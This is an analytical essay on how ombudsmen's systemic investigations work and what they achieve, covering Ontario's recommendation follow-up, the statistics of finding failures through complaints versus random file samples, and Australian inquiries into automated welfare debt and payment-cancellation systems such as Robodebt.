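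If the two kinds of work support each other, they probably share weaknesses too. An office that learns where to look from its complaints will tend to overlook people who do not complain. In 2025, after a complaint, Nymansson criticised a municipality in northern Sweden for not providing enough preschool in the language of the Sami, an indigenous people, although it receives state money to guarantee this. A member of the committee asked whether complaints showed any wider trend in the treatment of minorities. Nymansson replied that he had never seen another complaint of this kind, and that its rarity was part of the reason he had taken it up. But he could not tell from the lack of other complaints whether Sami children elsewhere were receiving the teaching they are entitled to by law.

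## Whether the investigations change anything, and what they cost

An ombudsman can prove that something is wrong but cannot order anyone to fix it. A public body that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act. Even if it then does what the ombudsman asked, such as changing a rule or hiring staff, the failure may continue, and the people affected need it to stop. In Northern Ireland, for example, letters about disability benefits were still hard to understand two years after the ombudsman's report.

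### Who counts the acceptances

Paul Dubé, Ontario's ombudsman from 2016 to 2026, wrote in his final report that public bodies "almost always" accept and implement the office's recommendations. In *Ombudsman Strategies for Getting to Yes and Beyond* (2017), he wrote that they had accepted and implemented more than 95% of the recommendations from the office's systemic investigations since 2005.

The office itself tracks whether its recommendations are carried out. In each systemic report, it asks the public body for written progress reports, often every six months. Many bodies send a chart listing every recommendation and what they have done about it. The lead investigator checks the chart, asks for more detail, and looks at new complaints, press coverage and information from advocacy groups. In 2014, the Ministry of Education received 113 recommendations about unlicensed daycares, where four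 children had died within seven months. Six months later it reported that it had carried out 55, and the investigators confirmed this. Checking is better than taking the ministry's word, but the investigators are judging the success of their own work.

The 95% probably includes promises still in progress. When Dubé published the figure, the ministry in charge of jails had yet to carry out seven of the 45 recommendations in a 2013 report on guards' use of force. The office was also still following up 60 recommendations it had made only eight months earlier.

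The acceptance rate also depends on what an ombudsman asks for. Dubé advises against recommendations that need money everyone knows will never arrive. His investigators ask officials what would work and show the body under investigation a draft before publication. They rarely change the draft afterwards, so officials do not simply bargain the recommendations down at that stage, but by then the investigators have already dropped ideas that were unlikely to succeed. This is sensible, because an impossible recommendation helps nobody, but an office could also raise its acceptance rate just by asking for less.

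Some recommendations also matter much more than others. In the daycare case, the ministry said it was already working on 95 of the 113 recommendations before the report came out, although the investigation may have prompted some of that work. The main exceptions to the 95% were what Dubé called key recommendations about the Special Investigations Unit, which investigates the police. They needed a change in the law, which had not happened nine years after the first report. The count for a single report can also vary. Marin made 23 recommendations in his lottery report, but Dubé later put the number at 75, perhaps because he counted the parts of each separately.

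Before 2005, an estimated 50 newborn babies a year in Ontario died or became severely disabled from conditions that wider testing could have detected. The government greatly expanded the tests after a report by the Ontario Ombudsman, André Marin. This was one of the office's greatest successes, but a count of accepted recommendations would miss it, because Marin withheld formal recommendations when the ministry was already making improvements.

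### Solitary confinement

Adam Capay, a 24-year-old prisoner, spent more than four years in solitary confinement at Thunder Bay Jail, and the corrections ministry's data on his case were wrong. Ontario Ombudsman Paul Dubé opened an investigation after Capay's story made headlines, according to Prison Insider's *Ontario ombudsman calls for sweeping changes to inmate segregation*. His report, *Out of Oversight, Out of Mind*, was published in April 2017 and made 32 recommendations. Dubé wanted the ministry to define solitary confinement clearly, limit it strictly, track it rigorously and report on it publicly. The ministry had repeatedly promised to restrict the practice, but he called its progress "slow and incomplete".

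The Ontario Ombudsman's 2017 press release was titled *Ministry agrees to address all recommendations for reform*, but in March 2026 Dubé wrote only that the ministry had accepted "many" of the recommendations. The word "address" may explain the difference, since a ministry can agree to address a recommendation without agreeing to do what it proposes.

Dubé's final report does not say how many of the 32 recommendations the ministry carried out. It mentions two changes. The ministry accepted a more realistic definition of solitary confinement, and regulations now forbid it for people with serious mental illness. But complaints suggest that jails do not follow this rule consistently. Full implementation also needs changes to the law, which the province had not completed nine years later. Dubé also pressed for reform in April 2018, in a submission to a legislative committee considering a bill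 on prisons, and in 2019, when he commented on proposed rules for reviewing decisions to isolate prisoners.

The office received a record 6,870 cases about jails and other correctional services in 2024–25, 55% more than the year before and over a fifth of its caseload. Solitary confinement was one of the main subjects, along with medical care, overcrowding, lockdowns and the use of force. These figures cannot show whether jails isolate more people than in 2017, because overcrowding has worsened and prisoners may have become more willing to complain. Accurate records of every placement could show this, which is one reason the recommendation to track placements matters.

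British Columbia's ombudsperson, Jay Chalke, applied a stricter test to a similar problem, the isolation of young people in custody, by counting only recommendations that the province had fully implemented. He made 26 recommendations in 2021, and the province had fully implemented three by April 2024, according to *B.C.’s failure to address isolation of jailed youth an ‘embarrassment’* (2024), a local news report. In many cases the ministry was "moving backwards", and vulnerable young people still spent long periods alone, according to CTV News' *B.C.'s handling of youth confinement an 'embarrassment'*. One difficult case does not contradict Ontario's average of 95%, but Chalke's published count let readers see how little the ministry had done.

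### Adults left in hospital

Dubé's *Nowhere to Turn*, published in August 2016, was about adults with developmental disabilities who were in crisis. His office had reviewed more than 1,400 complaints. Some families could no longer cope, and some people were living in hospitals or jails because no suitable home was available. The ministry responsible for social services accepted all 60 recommendations.

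Nine years later Dubé (2025), in *Investigation into whether the Ministry of Children, Community and Social Services* (better known as *Lost in Transition*), returned to the people in hospital and found that several of the failures from 2016 had continued. One person, called Jack in the report, had lived in hospital for more than eight years. For close to five of those years, staff did not recognise that he had a developmental disability. He moved to a home three months before he died.

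| What Dubé asked for in 2016 | How the ministry responded | What he found by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and consultation on housing for people with exceptional needs | It did some research and had a housing strategy by April 2018. | The number of people in funded supportive housing had not grown since 2017–18. |
| An inventory of suitable housing | It did not produce one. | The inventory was still missing. |
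| Regular information from hospitals about these patients | It replied that privacy rules prevented it from collecting this without consent. | Nobody had a reliable count. |
| Priority for people living in unsuitable places | It looked for ways to give them priority. | In 2024–25 it planned to fund 120 people on its community waiting list and funded none of them. |

In the third row, the ministry apparently accepted a recommendation while saying it could not carry it out. In the fourth, good intentions went unfunded because young people leaving children's services had priority for the money and used all of it.

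The ministry had planned to ask for $31 million to house people stuck in hospitals, jails and long-term care homes, but it dropped the request after a new government took office in 2018 and told ministries to cut spending. In his opening remarks to the press on *Lost in Transition*, Ontario Ombudsman Dubé said that progress had stalled and that the ministry had "never fully implemented" the recommendations. Four months later, he wrote in his final report that public bodies almost always implement his office's recommendations.

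Some money came later, but officials gave other reasons for it. In 2020 the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled that the province had violated a man's right to liberty by keeping him in a forensic hospital for six years because he had no suitable housing. The pandemic also made it more urgent to free hospital beds. In 2021 the social services and health ministries began a joint project, which moved at least 34 people into homes before the government declined to fund its expansion. The ruling may have led to spending because, unlike an ombudsman's recommendation, it was binding on the government, though the pandemic alone might have been enough.

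When the project began, the ministries estimated that more than 70 adults with developmental disabilities were in hospital without needing hospital care. In December 2024 the number was 124. Better reporting could explain part of the increase, and according to the ministry's figures, the number of people with high needs had been rising. Some of the 2016 recommendations may therefore have helped even though the problem grew. But by Dubé's account, the main cause, a shortage of housing, had not improved.

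Both ministries accepted all 24 of the new recommendations and are to report on their progress every six months. The promises made in 2016 were just as complete, so acceptance is weak evidence that the ministries will follow through.

### Why bodies accept advice they can refuse

Dubé argues that a good investigation makes its recommendations hard to refuse because the evidence is hard to dispute, the stories of those affected are moving, officials have had a fair hearing, the proposals are practical, and the public knows about them. The timing of several reversals suggests that publicity matters most. When Marin sent the Ontario Provincial Police his draft findings on trauma and suicide among officers, he considered their first reply a "bureaucratic brushoff". The commissioner accepted every recommendation a few days before Marin published.

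A change of minister can also help. In 2015 and early 2016 one ministry would not commit to better training for police in calming people down before using force. A new minister, two weeks into the job, accepted all 22 recommendations the day before Dubé published them. In 2009 the health ministry refused to lift a limit on public funding for Avastin, a cancer drug. The minister resigned over an unrelated matter within days of Marin's report, and the successor lifted the limit two months later, after critical press coverage and a price cut by the manufacturer. By September 2011, 712 patients had received the drug beyond the old limit.

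New ministers have no earlier refusal to defend, and they can take credit for the change. But a change of government can also undo an ombudsman's work. The government elected in Ontario in 2018 cut the spending planned after *Nowhere to Turn*. Accepted recommendations are most likely to last when a body can carry them out quickly. A single agency can introduce ticket-checking machines within months, but housing people with complex needs requires two ministries and new money every year.

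The office relies mainly on follow-up to see that promises are kept. By 2017 it had opened a second investigation into the same failure only once, after the government had not acted on the first report about the Special Investigations Unit. More often, it keeps asking for progress reports, and its staff watch the press and what members raise in the legislature. Follow-up can also catch a failure that recurs. In 2006 Marin criticised delays in paying disability benefits. The ministry accepted only five of his seven recommendations and offered to "study" the rest, including restitution. He pressed ministers and officials, and three months later the government set aside $25 million for about 19,000 people who had lost money. The ministry also promised to process claims within 90 days and consistently did so until 2010, when people began complaining again. By September 2011 the average was 98.5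 days, partly because applications had risen by 22%.

This kind of follow-up depends heavily on the same sources that usually prompt investigations, so a failure could return unnoticed if nobody complained or told a journalist. Complaint numbers are also hard to use as a measure of success. After the 2013 report on guards' use of force, Dubé described a dramatic decline in complaints from inmates. The office had received more than 350 in the four years before the investigation, or nearly 90 a year. It received 79 in 2014–15, only slightly below the old average, and 43 in 2015–16, which was a real drop. By 2024–25 the use of force was again among prisoners' main complaints.

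### Time, staff and surges of complaints

Large investigations take six months on average, but the length varies. Marin finished the lottery investigation in five months, while *Lost in Transition* took 32 months, from March 2023 to November 2025. Each report lists 14 people, including lawyers and managers who had other work, so team size does not explain the difference. For *Lost in Transition*, Dubé's investigators interviewed more than 120 people and had to trace a problem through two ministries, a health agency and many hospitals and charities. One of the seven patients in the report was still in hospital when it was published.

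Caseworkers with a normal load of complaints may have little time for systemic investigations. The International Ombudsman Institute's guide warns that an investigation without enough staff can be worse than none, because it moves slowly, leaves the problem unsolved and harms the office's reputation.

Announcing an investigation can create more work. One office, which the Institute does not name, received 3,500 complaints in the four weeks after it announced an inquiry into property taxes. Ontario's large office took in about 2,400 cases every four weeks in 2024–25, so a surge of that size would more than double its intake. The Institute advises deciding beforehand who will answer the new complaints and whether to deal with each one individually.

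These complaints are expensive to handle, but they also show that many people had kept quiet. In the three years before Dubé opened the hospital investigation, his office received 15 complaints about people with developmental disabilities stuck in hospital. In the 32 months after, it received more than 40. Publicity therefore roughly tripled the yearly number, though even the larger total was well below the 124 people hospitals reported in this situation at one point in time.

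In Ontario, systemic work has probably taken a modest share of the office's effort. From 2016 to early 2026 the office published 22 investigation reports, about two a year, some of them about a single child or town. In the nine years to March 2025 it received 245,874 cases. Its staff grew from 86 to 186, partly because the government gave it the work of two other offices and oversight of hundreds more public bodies. IOI's *35,000+ Ontarians sought help with more services than ever from Ontario's Ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office handled a record 35,023 cases in 2025–26, up 43% in three years.

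Evidence from Australia gives some support to the English critics who worried about diverted resources. Stuhmcke (2021) wrote that the national ombudsman's office had "consciously and steadily reduced" its intake of individual complaints while its systemic and auditing work grew. She had earlier found that the two kinds of work supported each other there, but she now concluded that the office was failing the people it was set up to serve.

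Her explanation is mostly about money. An ombudsman without an adequate budget can handle fewer individual complaints, cut staff, find other income, or take on new duties that come with funding, and she thought the Australian office had done all four. Some of its new duties, such as inspecting how law enforcement bodies use covert powers, have little to do with own-initiative investigations. Her two findings are compatible, because complaints and systemic inquiries can inform each other while the budget covers both. When it does not, individual complaints may be easier to cut, since an office can decline more of them.

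It is harder to say whether systemic investigations or individual casework achieves more for the same effort. Ontario's ten-year summary gives the number of cases, reports and recommendations, but not the hours staff spent on each or how many people were better off afterwards. Results also vary widely between investigations. The one into disability payments brought restitution to about 19,000 people, far more than the office could have helped by taking up their cases one at a time. Individual work may have done more good in *Nowhere to Turn*. During that investigation, the office helped 20 people move out of hospital by raising their cases with officials.

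## How many failures complaints and samples would each catch

An ombudsman with spare staff could have them answer more complaints or read files that nobody has complained about. Which choice uncovers more failures depends mainly on how many people a failure affects and how many of them complain.

Suppose a public body makes one million decisions a year, and an ombudsman's office has time to read a random sample of 300. Assume that affected people decide independently whether to complain, that a reviewer who opens a faulty file always spots the fault, and that a single complaint is enough to alert the office. These assumptions are too optimistic, and relaxing them changes some of the answers.

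### One common failure and one rare one

Failure A affects 2% of the decisions, or 20,000 people, but is hard for them to notice. Staff might be overlooking a rule that entitles some people to a slightly larger payment, or one AI model might be repeating the same error in every similar case. One affected person in 10,000 complains, so the office can expect two complaints a year, with a 14% chance of receiving none.

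Each file in the random sample has a 98% chance of being free of the failure. The chance that at least one of the 300 contains it is therefore

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

The sample would include six such files on average. If it included exactly six, the office could estimate that the failure affects 2% of decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 7,000 to 43,000 people. The office could not make such an estimate from two complaints, because 20 affected people could have produced them as easily as 20,000.

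A complaint rate of one in 10,000 is plausible because offices can hear very little even about harms that people notice. When the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman proposed to investigate Personal Independence Payment, the Department for Communities replied that it had made more than 180,000 decisions and that the ombudsman had formally referred only 12 complaint cases to it. The ombudsman later counted at least 21,853 claimants who had received the right award only after challenging a decision. That count covered nearly two more years, and most of these people did not need an ombudsman because a reconsideration or an appeal had worked. Still, anyone judging by the 12 cases would have badly underestimated how often decisions changed.

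Failure B affects only 20 people in the million, but it is serious and easy to notice, such as a payment that stops without explanation. Suppose they complain at the rate implied by Chris Gill's figures for dissatisfied people, 0.5 × 0.27, or 13.5%. The chance of at least one complaint is

1 − 0.865²⁰ ≈ 94%.

The random sample would include one of these 20 cases only about 0.6% of the time. To match the complaints, the office would have to read 135,000 files, or 13.5% of the total. At two hours a file, that would take one person about 160 years.

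A sample of 300 gives each affected person a 3 in 10,000 chance that the office reads their file. In Failure A, this is three times the chance that the person complains. In Failure B, it is 1/450 of the chance that the person complains. So the sample is more likely to reveal a failure when the share of affected people who complain is lower than the share of files the office reads. Whether the better method is likely to find the failure depends on how common the failure is.

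| Failure | People affected | Share who complain | Chance of at least one complaint | Chance that 300 random files include a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: common, rarely noticed | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 99.8% |
| B: rare, often noticed | 20 | 13.5% | 94% | 0.6% |
| Common, often noticed | 20,000 | 13.5% | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| Rare, rarely noticed | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

An ombudsman office can therefore find rare harms through complaints if victims notice them, but it needs samples to find common harms that victims miss. Either method has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case when the expected number is three. A sample of 300 decisions meets that threshold if the failure affects at least 1% of decisions, whether the body makes 50,000 decisions a year or 50 million. The expected number of complaints depends on how many people the failure affects, not on the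 percentage. If people complain at Gill's rate, 21 affected people are enough, but if only one in 10,000 complains, it takes 30,000.

The same arithmetic shows how much an office can conclude from a sample with no failures. According to the "rule of three" in Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, if an event does not occur in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. An office that found nothing wrong in 300 files could therefore say only that the failure probably affects fewer than 1% of decisions, which in this example could still be almost 10,000 people.

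Neither method is much use for the rare, hidden failure in the last row of the table. To find it, an office needs a lead on where to look. If all 20 cases came from one branch that made 1,000 decisions, reading 300 of that branch's files would have a 99.9% chance of uncovering at least one. In the Ontario lottery investigation, the journalists' count of wins by insiders similarly narrowed the search from thousands of major prizes to a couple of hundred.

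### Unequal treatment

Failure C is different because it does not appear in any single file. The body refuses 15% of applicants from one group and 10% of applicants from another group with equally strong claims. Each refusal may have a plausible reason. If the first group makes 100,000 applications a year, the body refuses 5,000 more of them than it would at the other group's rate, but nobody can identify which 5,000.

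To detect the gap, an office has to compare the two refusal rates in samples large enough to rule out luck. A rule of thumb gives the number of files it needs from each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates, and d is the difference between them. For Failure C, p is 0.125 and d is 0.05, so

n = 16 × 0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 0.05² = 700.

The office needs 700 files from each group, or 1,400 in all. This estimate uses a rule from Lehr (1992), *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, which he called a rough approximation. The rule applies only when the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For a 90% chance of detection, the 16 in the rule becomes 21 and the office needs about 920 files from each group.

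The 16 comes from how random variation shrinks as samples grow. With n files from each group, luck alone typically makes the two observed rates differ by about √(2p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. The office can rule out luck at the 5% level only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The true gap must be at least 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total, for the observed gap to exceed it 80% of the time. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times p(1 − p)/d².

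Because the rule divides by the square of d, detecting a small gap takes a large sample. If the body refused 12.5% of the second group instead of 10%, the office would need about 3,000 files from each group. A sample of 300, split equally, would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. It would miss Failure C roughly three times in four, although it would almost certainly include a case of Failure A.

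Sampling each group separately also greatly reduces the number of files an office has to read. If the first group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of all decisions would have to contain about 14,000 files to include 700 from that group. Where the body keeps electronic records of every decision, the office can compare refusal rates without sampling and spend its reading time on the harder question of whether the two groups' claims were equally strong.

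Complaints can also reveal unequal treatment, but only if somebody compiles them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a database of reports about a particular system, because one person cannot tell whether a bad experience is isolated or part of a pattern. The database's administrator would compare each group's share of the reports with that group's share of everyone who dealt with the system, and flag any group that was clearly over-represented.

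Suppose the two groups in Failure C are the same size and everyone the body refuses is equally likely to complain. The first group would submit 60% of the complaints, since 15 is 60% of 25. Lehr replaces the 16 with 8 when comparing against a known share, here 50%, so the rule gives about 200 complaints. That is far fewer than 1,400 files, because every complaint comes from someone the body refused, while most sampled files record approvals.

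Dai and colleagues tested the method on real data. In US reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the alarm threshold. Unequal mortgage refusals were harder to detect. The researchers simulated which of the applicants refused by three large American lenders in 2019 would report the refusal. At the lowest threshold, the first alarm came after 60 to about 2,000 reports on average. At the highest, it usually took thousands, and one combination of test and reporting pattern raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. Many of these numbers exceed 200 partly because the method watched 115 groups at once and checked them after every report, which requires stronger evidence to avoid false alarms.

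The method's weakness is that groups may differ in how readily they complain. If refused applicants in the first group of Failure C were two-thirds as likely to complain as those in the second, both groups would submit the same number of complaints, hiding the gap. A group that complained more readily could also appear to suffer discrimination when it did not. Dai and colleagues assume a limit on how much the groups' reporting can differ and raise the threshold for an alarm to match, but the reports cannot show whether that limit is right. Vulnerable people are probably less likely to complain, so the method may be least reliable for the groups that concern ombudsmen most.

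### Complaints that nobody connects

An office may receive a complaint about a systemic failure without recognising that the failure is systemic. The New Zealand Ombudsman's *How the Ombudsman chooses what to investigate* lists a pattern of similar complaints among the signs that an issue might suit a systemic investigation. If an office needed three similar complaints before it suspected a pattern, its chance of noticing Failure B from complaints would fall from 94% to about 52%, and Failure A from 86% to 32%. The random sample would still have a 94% chance of including at least three cases of Failure A. The reviewers would also read those cases together, whereas three complaints might reach three caseworkers months apart.

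An office can reduce this problem by recording complaints so that staff can search for similar ones. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many reporting systems are not designed to combine reports and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

### Reviewers who miss the fault

Random sampling also depends on what reviewers can recognise. If they spotted only half of the faulty files, the chance of finding Failure A in 300 files would still be about 95%. If they spotted one in ten, it would fall to 45%. Reviewers who wrongly criticised 2% of sound files would flag about six, as many as are truly faulty, and would estimate the failure at about twice its true rate.

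Such a review can fail, as one did at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefit claims by former members of the US armed forces. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors, so that judges could correct them. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared decisions with and without this review, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

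The board told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no errors, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Veterans are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so this figure doesn't show that three-quarters of all decisions were wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with a careful review. Ho and colleagues concluded that the review was probably ineffective by design, because the board was using it to produce a good accuracy figure, which finding errors would have lowered.

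An ombudsman has less reason to flatter the body under review, but still needs to know how many faults the reviewers miss. To estimate this, the office could have two people read the same files separately, or mix in files it already knows are faulty.

The board still had problems when Congress's auditors examined it. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reported that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three years, often because the board had not explained its findings adequately. The auditors could not verify the board's accuracy rate for two of the four years they checked because the board had lost data. They also found that the board did not assess whether its judges decided consistently. Checking drafts one at a time would not reveal inconsistency between judges, just as it would not reveal Failure C. The board rejected a recommendation to study consistency,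 arguing that judges must be independent and that cases differ. The auditors replied that they wanted evidence about inconsistency, not a rule forcing judges to agree.

Some faults leave no trace in the file, such as when a benefits office loses a medical certificate, and a reviewer can find them only by asking the person concerned. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions checks about 13,000 benefit cases a year to estimate how much it overpays and underpays. Its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told a committee of the UK Parliament that an error in state pensions "came up through the normal sampling". From about 2021–22, staff also contacted the pensioners in the sample to ask about their circumstances, including whether they should have received a form of protection for people who had stayed at home with children. The sample included people who might never have complained, and talking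 to them provided information missing from their records.

### Samples that are not random

The sample calculations all assume that files are selected at random, which ombudsmen rarely do. The Personal Independence Payment investigation, for example, sampled people who had appealed or complained. Neither the formula 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ nor the confidence interval around an estimated failure rate applies to samples like this.

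Generalising from such a group is risky, as one of the investigation's own figures shows. After its initial reviews, Capita asked for further evidence in 35% of the sample, against about 25% of all claims between August 2019 and April 2020. Part of the difference arises because only the 35% figure includes requests by telephone. But people who dispute a decision may also have had more complicated claims.

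An office can use both kinds of sample. If investigators had also read 100 claims chosen at random, that sample would have had at least a 95% chance of containing a case of any failure that affected 3% or more of all claimants, including those who never objected.

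## What ombudsmen found when they investigated automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, official decisions about individuals. If one of its rules is wrong, the software repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers, so an investigator who understands the rule may need only a few files to find the fault. The people affected rarely know the rule, only that they have received a demand for money or that a payment has stopped. Ombudsmen in Australia and Finland have investigated several such systems. In the best-documented case, an Australian scheme that journalists named Robodebt, the ombudsman's office missed the main fault.

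### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits through Centrelink, a service that the Department of Human Services ran at the time. The law bases each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office normally holds only yearly totals. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), a report by Richard Glenn, then Australia's acting national ombudsman, describes how the department dealt with this. Since 2004 the department had compared its own records with the tax office's and found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 riskiest. They asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They could spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding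 the real figures.

In July 2015 the department stopped asking employers about discrepancies and required people to explain them themselves. If they did not reply, or replied incompletely, the department averaged their income and demanded repayment of any benefit that the average implied they should not have received. Staff did this by hand until the department automated it in 2016. The department expected to pursue about 783,000 discrepancies in 2016–17.

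Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, claims a benefit and correctly reports that she has no income. If her employer's record wrongly shows her working all year, the software spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned an undeclared $1,000 in each fortnight she was on the benefit. Something similar happened to a complainant whom Glenn called Ms H. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there until the following June. The department demanded $5,874.53 from her and later reduced the debt to zero.

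The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's national office, received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The department sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people in 2016, or roughly 380 people for each complaint. The periods do not match exactly, but the complaint rate was clearly low. By the end of 2016 critics had suggested that averaging might be unlawful, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on officials' conduct in the affair. Glenn's office already knew where to look from complaints and press coverage when it opened its own-motion investigation in January 2017.

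### What the 2017 investigation examined

The office worked quickly and published its report on 10 April. Its staff visited the department, read its documents, met legal advice services and community groups, and used the complaints they had investigated as case studies. They did not recalculate a sample of debts.

Ombudsmen found that the department's first letters left out the telephone number of the team that could help. The letters asked people to "confirm" their income without explaining that the software might average it. Mr S, a security guard, confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, and received a demand for $3,777.43 that the department later cancelled. People also had to find payslips up to seven years old, although the tax office told those with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. The software added a 10% penalty unless the person gave a reasonable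 excuse, which some letters did not mention.

Glenn reported that five complainants' debts fell from a total of $16,211 to $1,210 once someone looked at their real earnings. The five were not a random sample, but a fall of more than 90% was a strong reason to check other debts.

The report nevertheless concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. This finding covered only the software's calculations, which would produce the right debt given the right earnings for each fortnight. The problem lay in what the department entered when it did not know the real earnings.

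Glenn also rejected press claims of a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who owed nothing after explaining a discrepancy, and it had been about the same under the old procedure. But it excluded people who never replied. Staff used to get those people's records from employers, while the new system averaged their income, so many more people could have received wrong demands without the figure changing. The report noted that the software was handling lower-risk cases than staff had, and so might pick up more people who owed nothing.

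The department told the office that it had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low. Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample, including people who had not answered the first letter. This was the right test, but he left it to the department he was investigating. He also did not include it in his eight formal recommendations, the last of which was for a "comprehensive evaluation" before the scheme expanded.

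The report's largest gap was that it did not answer whether the department could lawfully demand money based on an average, although the facts it presented led directly to that question. It explained that the benefit depended on fortnightly income and that yearly tax data lacked the detail to assess it accurately. It also quoted the department's own guidelines, which warned that averaging could give wrong results and that a debt needed evidence. On the narrower legal question of whether the automatic penalty left officials enough discretion, Glenn wrote that only the courts could decide.

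Readers took the report as approval. The National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the ombudsman had found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy. The scheme, which the department had paused in January 2017, resumed after the report came out.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked on progress two years later and announced that the department had agreed to all eight recommendations and made "significant progress" on them. The letters were better, but the averaging continued. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. By then the government had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to the Canberra Daily.

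### Why the inquiry missed the central flaw

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later examined the scheme and made 57 recommendations. Its main findings about the ombudsman were that the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office" and withheld important documents. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee quoted these findings in *Chapter 1*.

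The key document was legal advice from 2014, in which the Department of Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials from that department met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention it. The same day, one of them asked a departmental lawyer, in general terms, whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. The lawyer said yes without having details of the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

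When the ombudsman's office asked the department for its legal advice in February, the reply left out the 2014 document. After a further request the department supplied it, but falsely said that it concerned a different proposal and that the plan for averaging had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, had intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the ombudsman, and called this serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution because her admissions to the commission were inadmissible in a criminal court. It found that four of the other five people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

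The office's process also gave the Department of Human Services influence over the report. At the end of January the office sent the department an outline with initial observations and recommendations, and invited comments. One official told colleagues that this was a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". Another wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. The office sent the outline much earlier than it would usually send a draft for checking, and before it had asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice.

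Deception only partly explains the result. The ombudsman's office could have required documents and answers under threat of a penalty, but it only requested them, assuming that public servants would cooperate. It also had the 2014 advice, along with the false explanation, before it published. It could have recommended that the department refer the legal question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that Glenn took none of the available steps to settle that question, and that he should still have published the text on legality that his office had drafted. A paragraph stating that the question was open would have been accurate on any reading of the evidence.

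The investigation's scope also contributed. Glenn chose his topics based on the complaints, which were mostly about confusing letters, missing payslips and poor service. He also declined to comment on the policy behind the scheme, but averaging was both a policy and a possible breach of the law. Stuhmcke had already observed in 2021 that the office improved the rollout without questioning the need for the scheme.

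The Royal Commission judged that the investigation "did more harm than good", because the government could cite it against critics. The usual objections to own-initiative work, about cost and politics, overlook this serious risk. When an ombudsman investigates a whole system and reports that it works, later critics can be easier to dismiss than if the office had declined a complaint and left the question open. The harm comes mainly from vague wording about what the office did not test.

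The Royal Commission recommended giving officials a legal duty to help the ombudsman and giving the ombudsman's staff wider access to departments' records. In 2024 the government introduced a bill to Parliament that would let the staff search computer systems themselves, including remotely. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman had been carried out. Direct access would have let Glenn's staff look for the legal advice without relying on the officials who wanted to hide it. It would also let investigators draw their own random sample instead of relying on files that the public body picks, as the Welsh homelessness investigation did.

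### The same office in 2025: cancelled jobseekers' payments

Australians who receive unemployment benefits must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending interviews. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason. The employment department and the benefits agency operate it together, and can suspend, reduce or cancel payments. The law used to require cancellation in some circumstances. Parliament changed it in 2022 so that a human decision-maker had to consider the person's situation first, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. AAP, the Australian news agency, reported that this happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

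According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, on 27 November 2024 employment department staff told the ombudsman's office about possibly unlawful cancellations. On 6 December the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, raised similar concerns. ACOSS (2025) described the investigation as a response to its complaint.

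The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened the investigation on 4 February 2025. In *Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*, he explained that, unlike the 2017 inquiry, it would examine whether the decisions were lawful as well as fair and reasonable. He later widened the scope, and his first report, in August 2025, found that the cancellations under this part of the law were not lawful.

The report also found that the employment department had never set up digital safeguards that Parliament had required when it changed the law, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Advocacy groups had warned for years that automated penalties would fall hardest on vulnerable people, but their warnings did not cover this fault, which arose only when the law changed without a matching update to the software.

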